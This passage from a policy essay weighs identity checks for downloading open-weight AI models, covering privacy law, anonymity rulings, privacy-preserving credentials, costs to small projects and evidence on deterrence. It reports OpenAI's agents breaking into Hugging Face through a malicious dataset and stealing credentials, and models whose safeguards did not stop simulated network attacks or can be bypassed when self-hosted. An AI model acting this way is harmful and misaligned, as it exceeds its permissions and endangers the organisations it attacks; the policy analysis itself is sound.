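Verification is also a problem for a pseudonymous publisher, because a controller must tell people its identity and contact details when it collects their data. The hobbyist therefore probably couldn't run a lawful identity check and keep her pseudonym. Having the hosting site run the check might not relieve her of all a controller's duties. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court of Justice held that the administrator of a Facebook page was a joint controller with Facebook of visitors' data, even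 though the administrator saw only statistics.

In the United States, Illinois requires written permission before a private party, including an individual, collects face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless one. The law largely exempts banks, which are subject to separate privacy rules, but has no exemption for hobbyists.

Requiring every publisher to check identities would also help criminals, because people would get used to sending passports to strangers. Someone could upload a tempting model under a false name, put a lawful-looking identity check in front of it, and collect documents to sell. It would be much safer for the hosting site to check each visitor once and tell publishers only whether the visitor had passed.

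Anthropic and OpenAI already limit what they learn about users when they check ages. Anthropic's contractor, Yoti, deletes the user's images as soon as it has checked them and sends Anthropic only a pass or a fail, according to *Age assurance on Claude*. OpenAI uses Persona for age checks in Italy and doesn't receive the ID or selfie, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*. Both companies could limit what they learn about developers in the same way, but only for questions with a yes-or-no answer.

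### The right to read and publish without a name

In the United States, a law requiring people to identify themselves before sharing models would also face a constitutional objection. The Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ban on anonymous handbills in *Talley v. California* (1960) and an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). The Court said that people may have good reasons to hide their names, such as fear of retaliation, and that anonymous authors have contributed a great deal to public debate.

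*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) offers a closer comparison to a rule about downloads. Congress had ordered the post office to hold back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck the law down because people would hesitate to tell the government that they wanted such material. A law that made Americans register before downloading a Chinese model would resemble that requirement, particularly if the government could see the register.

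These cases help only as far as courts treat a model as speech, which is doubtful for weights that people download mainly to run. The argument is stronger for a dissident who fine-tunes a model to answer questions that a government censors than for someone who rounds a model's weights so that it fits on a smaller computer. The dissident is expressing much more and has an obvious reason to stay anonymous.

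Supporters of identity checks can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas age-verification law. The law requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep such material from children, that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, and that adults have no right to avoid the check. The Court found that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The law need not be the least restrictive one possible. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have made Texas show that no less burdensome method would work as well.

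After the ruling, it is hard to argue that requiring ID to read something is always unconstitutional. But the majority relied on minors having no right to the material, and adults who want a language model are not a comparable group. Texas also needed to know only whether a visitor was over 18, and its law forbids websites and their contractors to retain identifying information. A KYC rule instead requires the supplier to collect a name and keep it for years.

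Even without *Paxton*, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if it saw the rule as aimed at what a model does, as the Second Circuit saw the restriction on the DVD program in *Corley*. Under that test, an identity check limited to a few models with demonstrated dangers would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A check on every download would be much harder to defend, especially if the government could get the same information without collecting names.

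### Proving one fact without showing the document

Privacy-preserving credentials are one way for verification to reveal less. Each is a digital file that an issuer, such as a passport office, gives to someone after checking their documents once. The holder keeps it on a phone and can use it to prove individual facts to websites.

In a fairly simple version, the issuer lists each fact about the holder separately: name, date of birth, nationality, "over 18". It adds a long random number to each fact and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. The issuer then signs the list of codes with a digital signature that anyone can check but only the issuer can produce.

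When a website asks whether the holder is over 18, the phone sends that one fact, its random number and the signed list of codes. The website hashes the fact with the random number, finds the resulting code on the list and checks the issuer's signature. The phone must also prove that it holds a secret key linked to the credential, so that a copied file is useless by itself. The website can see that the list contains other codes, but it can't read the name or birth date behind them. Without the random numbers, the website could work out the birth date by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and seeing which one matched.

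This version hides the person's name, but the signature and the codes are the same each time. Two websites can compare them and recognize the same person, and the issuer can too if a website passes them on. The issuer can partly solve this by giving each phone a batch of single-use credentials. A more thorough solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing why. The phone proves that it holds a valid signature on a credential containing "over 18", but sends neither the signature nor the codes. Each proof looks different, and the website learns only that the person is over 18.

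Developers can't use such a credential for the main checks at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both require a physical ID and refuse digital ones, including mobile driver's licenses. The companies may consider a photographed card and a live selfie harder to fake. For Anthropic's age check, however, users who have Yoti's app can share a verified "over 18" result from it.

How much these methods could help with KYC depends on what the rule requires. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models depended on nationality, and a credential can prove that someone is an American without revealing their name. It could also prove that a university employs someone in a biology laboratory, if the university issued credentials. Sanctions screening is harder because the lists change and many people have similar names. An issuer that knows the holder's name could check the lists and issue a new "not listed" credential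 every day. But a credential wouldn't help if the rule requires the supplier to record the customer's name.

### The European wallet and personhood credentials

The EU has made the biggest attempt to give people such credentials. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials, by about the end of 2026. People don't have to use it. The wallet must let them share selected facts and use pseudonyms. Organizations that want information from it must register and declare what they intend to request. A hosting site could register, but a pseudonymous hobbyist could not without giving up her pseudonym.

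A company may not refuse a pseudonym from the wallet unless EU or national law requires the company to identify the user. At present, this rule would help a developer who wanted to download a model under a pseudonym through a site that accepted the wallet. A KYC law would remove this protection because it would require the site to identify the developer.

In *Cryptographers' Feedback on the EU Digital Identity's ARF* (2024), Carsten Baum, Jan Camenisch and colleagues objected that the wallet's planned signatures would let websites and issuers connect a person's visits. They recommended signatures designed for zero-knowledge proofs. In 2025 Google released code that produces such proofs from the older signatures, so issuers may not have to replace their existing systems. Whether a country's wallet prevents tracking will depend on which technique it adopts.

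A personhood credential proves even less than an age credential. It shows only that its holder is a real person with no other credential from the same issuer. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Personhood Credentials*, mainly as a defense against AI systems that pose as large numbers of people online. The holder's phone combines a secret number in the credential with a website's name to produce a code for that site. A person always gets the same code on the same site, but nobody can link it to their code on another, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

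This would help against the account farms that Anthropic accused of distilling its models. If each account needed a different code, the credentials would limit the number of accounts much as requiring a different passport for each one does. Anthropic could also ban codes, which would provide most of an identity check's protection against repeat offenders without requiring the company to hold any names.

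Resold accounts would still be a problem, because someone could rent out a credential as easily as a login. Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its Trusted Access for Cyber program to log in with a key stored on a physical device. Biometric Update notes that this makes the key much harder to steal by phishing. The requirement does little to stop a member from handing the device to a buyer.

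A personhood credential could limit each person to one approved download of an open-weight model. A ban would have no effect on someone who already had the file.

### Tracing someone who has proved only a fact

If a website learns only that a visitor is an adult American, it has no name to give the police when that visitor commits a crime. Investigators would have to rely on payments, IP addresses or the suspect's mistakes, as CrowdStrike did with the hacker who left his folders open. A purely private proof is therefore inadequate for a government that wants identity checks mainly to catch people afterwards.

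Some designs keep names hidden until a court orders their release. The simplest divides the record between two companies. A verification company stores the person's name with a random code, and the AI company stores the same code with the account. Neither company alone can connect the name to the account's activity, but a court can order both to hand over their records. The arrangement is cheap and needs no new mathematics. However, the verification company still holds documents that could be stolen, and the two companies could secretly combine their records.

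A cryptographic version avoids the central store. The holder's phone encrypts the name so that only an appointed custodian can read it, sends the encrypted name to the website, and proves that it matches the name in the credential. The website stores the encrypted name, and if a court approves, the custodian decrypts that one name.

The scheme can also split the custodian's key among several organizations. Suppose any three of five organizations can open a box together, and each has a 1 percent chance of being hacked in a given year. If the hacks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three shares of the key that year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single custodian. The hacks may well not be independent, since all five organizations could run the same faulty software or answer to the same government. Splitting the key makes legitimate requests slower, because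 three organizations have to agree.

Earlier systems for lawful access have failed in two ways. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but attached a field that officials could use to recover the key. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the field, so that a call looked compliant but officials could not decrypt it. Requiring a phone to prove that its encrypted name is genuine would prevent that trick. The opposite failure came to light in November 2024, when the FBI and CISA reported that Chinese government hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

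A system that can reveal developers' names over a serious crime can also reveal them for other reasons, and lawmakers can lower the standard after everyone has enrolled. Because models are downloaded across borders, the custodians would also have to decide whether to treat an order from a court in Moscow the same as one from Ohio. A dissident would want to know the answer before uploading a fine-tuned model. A rule like the one in *Tattered Cover*, which requires a compelling need and a hearing before anyone opens a record, would limit abuse in countries with independent courts.

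Court-ordered identification also works much better for hosted models than for downloads. If someone uses a hosted model to plan an attack, the provider can identify the account, and the court can unseal one name. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, investigators may work out which model it was, but 10,000 people may have downloaded the same file. The court would have to unseal all 10,000 names, and the suspect may still not be among them, because they may have got a copy from somebody else. A separate watermark in each copy could narrow the search to one name, but only if the police recovered the file.

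## Effects on small developers, researchers and open projects

Before a court can unseal the names of 10,000 people who downloaded a model, someone has to check each person's identity. For open-weight models, that job could easily fall to a volunteer, a student or a two-person company, because individuals and small groups publish many of the files that people download.

### The projects a duty would reach

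Hugging Face held 2.96 million public models in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's mid-year report. About 85.6 percent of these models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5 percent, or roughly 44,000, account for 99.2 percent of all downloads. A separate analysis on Hugging Face found that 50 accounts receive about 80 percent of the site's downloads.

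A duty that applied only to a few big companies could miss many downloads, because some of the busiest accounts belong to individuals. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70 percent before 2022 to 37 percent in 2025. The share of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 to 39 percent, and universities had 9 percent. One individual, known as Bingsu, received 5.3 percent of all downloads made in a model's first year, compared with 6.5 percent for Google.

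Small groups also make many derivatives. Constellation Research quotes the mid-year report's count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 180 to 210 more appearing every day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026). Different counting methods may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. A regulator would have to choose a counting method before it could say how many projects a rule covered.

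Much of this work involves making models fit on ordinary computers. In August, Hugging Face hosted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format people use to run models on their own machines. The Qwen team had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire. The hobbyist who compressed the medical model is therefore a fairly typical distributor.

### A volunteer project with 50,000 downloads a month

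The price of a basic identity check is easy to find. Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities* lists $1.50 for checking an identity document and comparing it with a selfie. Persona charges $250 a month for the first 500 checks and $1.50 for each additional check, according to Trust Swiftly, a competing vendor. Didit, another vendor, advertises a full check for $0.33.

A volunteer project with 50,000 downloads a month would pay $75,000 a month to check every download at Stripe's price, but one person can account for many downloads. Hugging Face counts any web request for a model's files as a download, as Interconnects explains, and automated software makes many of those requests. Even the cleaner data that Longpre and colleagues used can count the same user once a day for each model. If each person's software fetched the model once a day on 20 working days a month, 50,000 downloads would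 come from 2,500 people.

A sensible project would check each person once and give them a login that their software could use afterwards. The table assumes that each month after the first brings a fifth as many new users as the first month did.

| Whom the project checks | Checks in the first year | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at every download | 600,000 | $900,000 | $198,000 |
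| First-time users: 10,000 in the first month, then 2,000 a month | 32,000 | $48,000 | $10,560 |
| First-time users: 2,500 in the first month, then 500 a month | 8,000 | $12,000 | $2,640 |

Checking only first-time users cuts the bill by about 95 percent or more, but even $2,640 is a lot for a project with no income. The cost falls further if the hosting site checks each person once for all the projects it hosts. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and checking all of them would cost $19.5 million at Stripe's list price or $4.3 million at Didit's, before any volume discount. The site would also have to check people who download without an account.

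These prices don't include the cost of staff to handle failed checks. Stripe says that poor photographs are the most common reason for rejecting legitimate users. If 3 percent of the 32,000 people in the middle row needed help and each case took ten minutes, a volunteer would spend 160 hours a year on these cases, or four 40-hour weeks.

The project would also need written procedures, a secure way to keep records and probably a lawyer. No published figures seem to exist for what this would cost an open-weight project. A 2016 Thomson Reuters survey found that financial firms spent an average of $60 million a year on customer checks. That figure is a very poor guide to an open-weight project's costs, because banks trace company owners and recheck customers for years, while a project's contact with a downloader may end in a minute.

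The 2024 cloud proposal is a somewhat better guide to the work involved because it covered identification at sign-up. According to Mondaq, it would have given providers a year to set up identification programs. Many of those providers already had billing departments and lawyers. A volunteer project would have to start without them, so the fixed costs could matter more to it than the price per check.

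### People who give up, and people who can't pass

Some legitimate users will leave if they have to show a passport to download a model. Nobody appears to have measured how many do, so the available numbers come from other industries.

Signicat, which sells identity services, reported in 2022 that 68 percent of the European consumers it surveyed had abandoned a financial application in the previous year. This is the share who gave up at least once, so the share of applications abandoned could be much lower. But people want a bank account more than they want to try one of several similar models. Pornhub's owner said the site's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 percent after it began checking ages there in 2023. Its visitors had unusually strong reasons to avoid showing identification, and the company opposed the law requiring the checks.

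Model downloads probably fall between these cases. A company that has chosen a model for a product will accept an identity check, but someone casually comparing six models may skip one that requires a selfie. Losing casual users would hurt small projects more because they depend on these users, some of whom later report faults or contribute improvements.

Other people would be willing to take the check but unable to pass it. Some developers would have a valid document that the supplier's contractor can't read or the supplier won't accept. Stripe accepts documents from over 100 countries, which could leave out dozens of others. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, but very few of them are likely to be fine-tuning models.

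Ordinary verification limits can also exclude legitimate developers. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organization, so a programmer who helps run three small open-source projects can verify one and has to find colleagues to verify the other two. The limit would hardly affect a company with thousands of employees.

University groups would have similar trouble. If a lecturer asks 40 students to download a model for a class, checking their identities costs only $60 at Stripe's price. But if two students can't pass the check, the lecturer has to change the assignment or give them a copy of the model, which a rule on redistribution might forbid. A university could solve this by vouching for its students, if the law allowed the hosting site to rely on the university's records.

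A rule based on nationality would do more damage, because foreign students could not comply by filing paperwork. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and cites a count by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. These figures overstate how many people a deemed export rule would affect, since many foreign-born researchers have become citizens or permanent residents. Still, losing a fifth of the engineers on a project would be a serious problem for a laboratory, and a four-person start-up may lose its only specialist.

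Researchers can't always use a hosted model instead. In comments to NTIA in 2024, Hugging Face argued that access through an API makes some research less reliable, because the provider can hide parts of the output or change the model during a study. But it suggested that an independent organization could control access to a model and admit people with well-founded research projects. Researchers could probably accept such a check if someone paid for the reviewers and they answered within days.

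### The July break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team ran into restrictions meant for attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The team wanted to use AI models to separate the real damage from decoys, which meant giving the models large amounts of attack code.

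The safeguards on leading hosted models blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The team ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, though it adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

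The nonprofit OpenMined instead argues in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own* that the providers lacked a way to verify who was asking and why. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that its security team was analyzing them, a provider could have made a narrow exception. OpenMined develops technology for such proof, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. OpenAI and Anthropic ran vetting programs for security work at the time, and it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had applied to either.

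The episode therefore supports identity checks on hosted models when passing one gives a defender more freedom. It also shows the danger of making such checks the only way to get a capable model. Hugging Face is well known and could have passed almost any check on downloading GLM-5.2, but a small firm that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night might have to wait until Monday for approval.

GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so at 4 bits each it takes up about 377 gigabytes. In the comments on Hugging Face's post, one reader asked whether firms without expensive servers could do the same analysis, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers were enough. That is plausible, since four of them have 512 gigabytes of memory in total. A small company could afford this kind of defense if it could get the weights in time.

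### How people abroad reacted to the June shutdown

The June order on Anthropic's models gave foreign suppliers a sales argument. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any business could download and use across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promoted its Fugu Ultra as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defense contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

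Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, describe the three foreign announcements as responses to the shutdown. The shutdown could have affected only the timing and advertising, because leading models take too long to train for it to have prompted their development. The move toward Chinese models also started earlier. Lambert and Brand (2026) found that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in the summer of 2025, about a year before the order.

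Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite data from OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. But Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's users are a limited group and that its numbers overrepresent models people can't reach through an API elsewhere. None of this evidence shows how many customers left American suppliers because of the June order.

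The reactions are better evidence of what customers fear. A start-up in São Paulo that builds its product on a hosted American model now knows it can lose access overnight, even if it has done nothing wrong. If it downloads an open-weight model, it keeps a working copy even if the supplier later changes the rules. A nationality check on downloads would reduce that security, because the start-up might not be able to download the next version. An identity check that accepted Brazilian documents would be much less threatening, though customers might reasonably worry that a government could later add a nationality test to it.

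### Whether identity duties favor large closed providers

Large providers of hosted models already have customer accounts, payment records, legal departments and contracts with identity-checking companies. Know-Your-Customer rules would add to their costs, but they would be extending a system they already run. A volunteer project would have to build one, and its model would lose one of the main attractions of open models because people could no longer use it without telling anyone.

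David Sacks, the White House adviser, made a broader version of this complaint in July, amid reports that the government might restrict Chinese open models. According to SiliconANGLE, he wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open source competition". His remark is about their motives, but even a well-meant duty could push small projects out.

Some evidence from privacy law suggests that compliance costs lead small developers to stop releasing their work. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the EU's privacy rules took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The GDPR covers far more than identity checks, so the size of its effect can't be applied to Know-Your-Customer rules. But many apps, like many open-weight models,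 come from individuals who earn little or nothing from them and can easily stop.

The complaint is weaker when it treats open models as a single group. Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia also publish open weights, and they could pay for checks as easily as OpenAI could. A duty to run checks would probably help these three companies compete with smaller open projects. It would also help large hosting sites, because an individual who can't run a check would have to publish through a site that can. Hosted models already have about 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue, according to research that Longpre and colleagues cite, so some of the competition that a duty would suppress is between open projects.

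The effect also depends on who has to comply. If the law covered downloads but not hosted models, it would favor closed providers. A law that covered both above the same capability threshold would be more even-handed, and closed providers would have many more people to check. Checking 100 million users at $0.33 each would cost $33 million, which a company with billions in revenue could afford.

### What an exemption would have to specify

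Supporters of identity requirements can reply that a law could spare small projects by exempting models that are too small or too weak to be dangerous. This is largely right when measured by the number of projects, since a rule that ignored every model with fewer than 200 downloads would exempt 85.6 percent of the models on Hugging Face.

Download counts are a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which converts sentences into numbers so that software can search them by meaning, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. A threshold based on downloads would cover it before almost any other model. It would also cover the publisher Bingsu, whose most popular models find faces and hands in pictures.

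An exemption based on the number of parameters would work better. Among models that state their size, those with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads and those with more than 100 billion for about 1 percent, so exempting models below 100 billion would have spared about 99 percent of those downloads from checks. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and improved training may give a 30-billion-parameter model abilities that once required ten times as many parameters.

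Testing for the dangerous ability itself, such as helping someone attack a power grid, would be more accurate. A volunteer can't be expected to run that test, so the law would have to assign it to someone else. The regulator could publish a list of covered models, and a hobbyist would only have to look up the model she started from. The EU's AI Act offers a partial precedent. As OpenMined explains, a provider can argue that a model above the Act's computing threshold doesn't belong in the most advanced class, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold to that class.

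The law would also have to say whether it covers derivatives of a listed model. Leaving them out would let anyone escape the duty by compressing the file. But if they are covered, someone who only converts a listed model to GGUF takes on the same duty as the laboratory that trained it, and the exemption no longer protects many of the people it was meant for. A parameter limit would have to count an adapter together with its base model, because an adapter with far fewer than 1 billion parameters may work only with a model of 100 billion.

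Exempting small developers would be riskier than exempting weak models, because a team of two with no revenue could strip the safeguards from a powerful model. It would make more sense to require identity checks based on a model's capability, and to assign responsibility for running them based on the publisher's size. A large company could run its own checks, while an individual could rely on the hosting site's and never handle users' passports. The law would need to treat related accounts as one publisher, or a company could avoid this responsibility by splitting itself into several small ones.

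The rules would also need to set how long a publisher has to comply once its model loses the exemption. A year, as the cloud proposal allowed, is reasonable for a company building a permanent system. But Hugging Face reports that people engage with an open model for an average of about six weeks, so most demand for the file would pass before a one-year deadline. If the deadline were a few days, a volunteer who was away could miss it and break the law. The hosting site could avoid both problems by turning on its own check as soon as the regulator lists a model, without waiting for the uploader to act.

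## The argument for extending identity checks to open weights, premise by premise

A list of covered models and a check at the hosting site would settle who does the checking, but not whether it would stop anyone from misusing a model. The argument for identity checks on downloads has five premises, and it needs all of them:

1. Some downloadable models can seriously help attackers.
2. Identity checks would deter or expose a meaningful share of those attackers.
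3. The checks would still matter once copies exist.
4. No less intrusive measure would do as well.
5. The benefit would exceed the cost.

Developers can't recall published weights or see how people use them, so the download is their last chance to ask a recipient anything. The strongest version of the argument covers only a handful of very capable models. An identity check would take an honest user a few minutes and would force an attacker to give a real name, fake one or look elsewhere.

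### Who wants identity checks and who doesn't

Hardly anyone has proposed checking the identity of everyone who downloads an open-weight model. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, come closest. They would let anyone download small teaching models anonymously. Users of research and development models would face registration, identity checks and monitoring, with stricter requirements for more capable models. Developers could offer the strongest of these models as gated downloads. They would not publish the weights of frontier models, which only vetted organizations could use. Toh and Jain accept that this would not eliminate misuse.

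Özcan and colleagues also want tiers, but would base a model's release on evidence that its risks are manageable rather than on who is asking for it.

The bluntest objection comes from *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an essay Just Security published in the months after DeepSeek released R1. It argues that export controls on open models would force developers to adopt KYC checks, "destroying the core of open access", while doing little about foreign misuse. But it also suggests restricting the riskiest models, such as those that could help design a bioweapon, to vetted researchers, so it opposes identity checks only as a general condition of access.

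Nvidia organized an open letter supporting open weights in July 2026, when Moonshot had just announced Kimi K3 and the Trump administration was considering restrictions. The letter was published on July 24 as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control released weights and modified versions are hard to trace. They don't mention identity checks, but they oppose prohibition and premature restrictions and want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

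Google and OpenAI signed a little late, and Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement published by Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not for identity checks on downloads.

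Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. This seems overstated for the testing proposal, since Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The accusation is more plausible for the most capable models, if developers would have to withhold those that fail the tests.

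Amodei argues that stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." His argument also counts against identity checks, because a register of downloaders would likewise consist largely of legitimate businesses, researchers and hobbyists.

### What downloadable models can do for an attacker

The evidence that open models can help attackers is strongest for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated computer networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten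 months behind through most of 2025.

One of the simulations, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Kimi K3 on it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it a way in and told it to attack. Its safeguards did not prevent it from trying.

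Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on a broader index of hacking ability.

Epoch AI also found that an attacker could use GLM-5.3 to exploit security flaws in the Firefox browser. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to write programs that exploit the flaws in six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

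The cost of running these models is unlikely to put off a serious attacker. AISI estimates that a long attempt at a simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for closed models. Kimi K3 needs more hardware because it has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes and would need three servers with eight H100 chips each. Renting those servers would cost $72 an hour at the $3 per chip per hour assumed earlier.

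The evidence on biology is thinner. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting in August 2025, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The best models in the test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. CAISI, the American institute, found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, and that people who run it themselves can get around its safeguards. But growing a virus takes much more than answering questions about laboratory work, and these tests don't show how many people a model would enable to do it.

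Skeptics can point out that the simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3 also never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, running arbitrary code on the target, in 41 trials on flaws in Chrome's software, while the strongest models did so in about 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but suggests that early tests of K3 make the alarm look excessive.

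Another objection is that defenders benefit too. The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, thinks a system that stops one attack can help fend off millions more. Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Amodei expects a similar imbalance in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to produce and distribute than a virus takes to spread.

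Both sides could be right about different targets. A browser company can use GLM-5.3 to find its own flaws first, while a small hospital may have no one to run it. The first premise seems to hold for hacking with a few of the largest open models. It is plausible for biology, and the risk is serious enough to plan for, but the public evidence is much weaker.

### Whom a check would stop

Zhang classifies attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organization, infrastructure, money and how long they are prepared to work. Someone with little of any of these may well give up when a website requires a passport, and would also gain the most from a capable model. A criminal group with money and several months to spare can buy an identity, but it needs the model's help less. The best reason to expect identity checks to work is that they would most deter the attackers who gain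 the most from AI.

The claim that identity checks on hosted models deter attackers is only an inference. Nobody appears to have measured how many attackers they have deterred, and people who give up rarely leave evidence. Most known cases involve people who got through, so they make the checks look less effective than they are.

CrowdStrike (2026) reported that an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests to a company's AI models in two minutes. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker had taken over an existing identity at a cloud provider, given it administrator privileges, and submitted the intended-use form that the provider required before unlocking the model. Checking the customer's identity when the account was opened would not have prevented this.

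Organizations can be faked as well. ASIS says the North Korean group Famous Chollima created entire companies with AI-generated websites, GitHub accounts and email systems. A reviewer who approves applicants by looking at their employer's website could easily accept someone from one of these companies. According to Avis, the man who attacked South Korean financial firms had a chatbot draft a résumé that presented him as a security researcher and counted his own break-ins as experience. Programs that vet security researchers look for that sort of experience, though a careful reviewer would ask who had authorized the work.

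Banking has the longest record with identity checks, and the results are not encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize well under 1 percent, and probably about 0.2 percent, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. But the estimate doesn't count the laundering that the checks deter, and nobody knows how much that is.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) report a better test. They posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for these firms to identify the real owner of each company they set up. Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any at all. A rule for model downloads would also depend on many small suppliers with little to gain from turning people away.

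Companies that make DNA to order offer a closer comparison, because they too are trying to prevent a rare catastrophe. Many check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus and ordered them from 38 companies, 36 of which sent them. The experiment mainly exposed weaknesses in checking sequences, so it doesn't show that checking customers is useless.

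A DNA supplier can also judge customers by what they order. If a company with no laboratory orders part of a dangerous virus, the supplier has reason to ask questions. Everyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets the same file, whether they want to repair a browser or attack one, so its supplier can judge them only by their identity.

The United States has also tried identity checks on pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that people can turn into methamphetamine. From 2004, states and then Congress moved it behind the counter, limited purchases, and made buyers show identification and sign a log. The Government Accountability Office found in 2013 that the number of illegal laboratories fell until 2007 and then rose again. Producers had found a simpler recipe and were paying groups of people to buy the legal maximum at one shop after another. The early fall is some of the best evidence that making a purchase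 harder can reduce misuse. However, the checks came with purchase limits, and producers had to keep buying more tablets, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can keep using the same copy.

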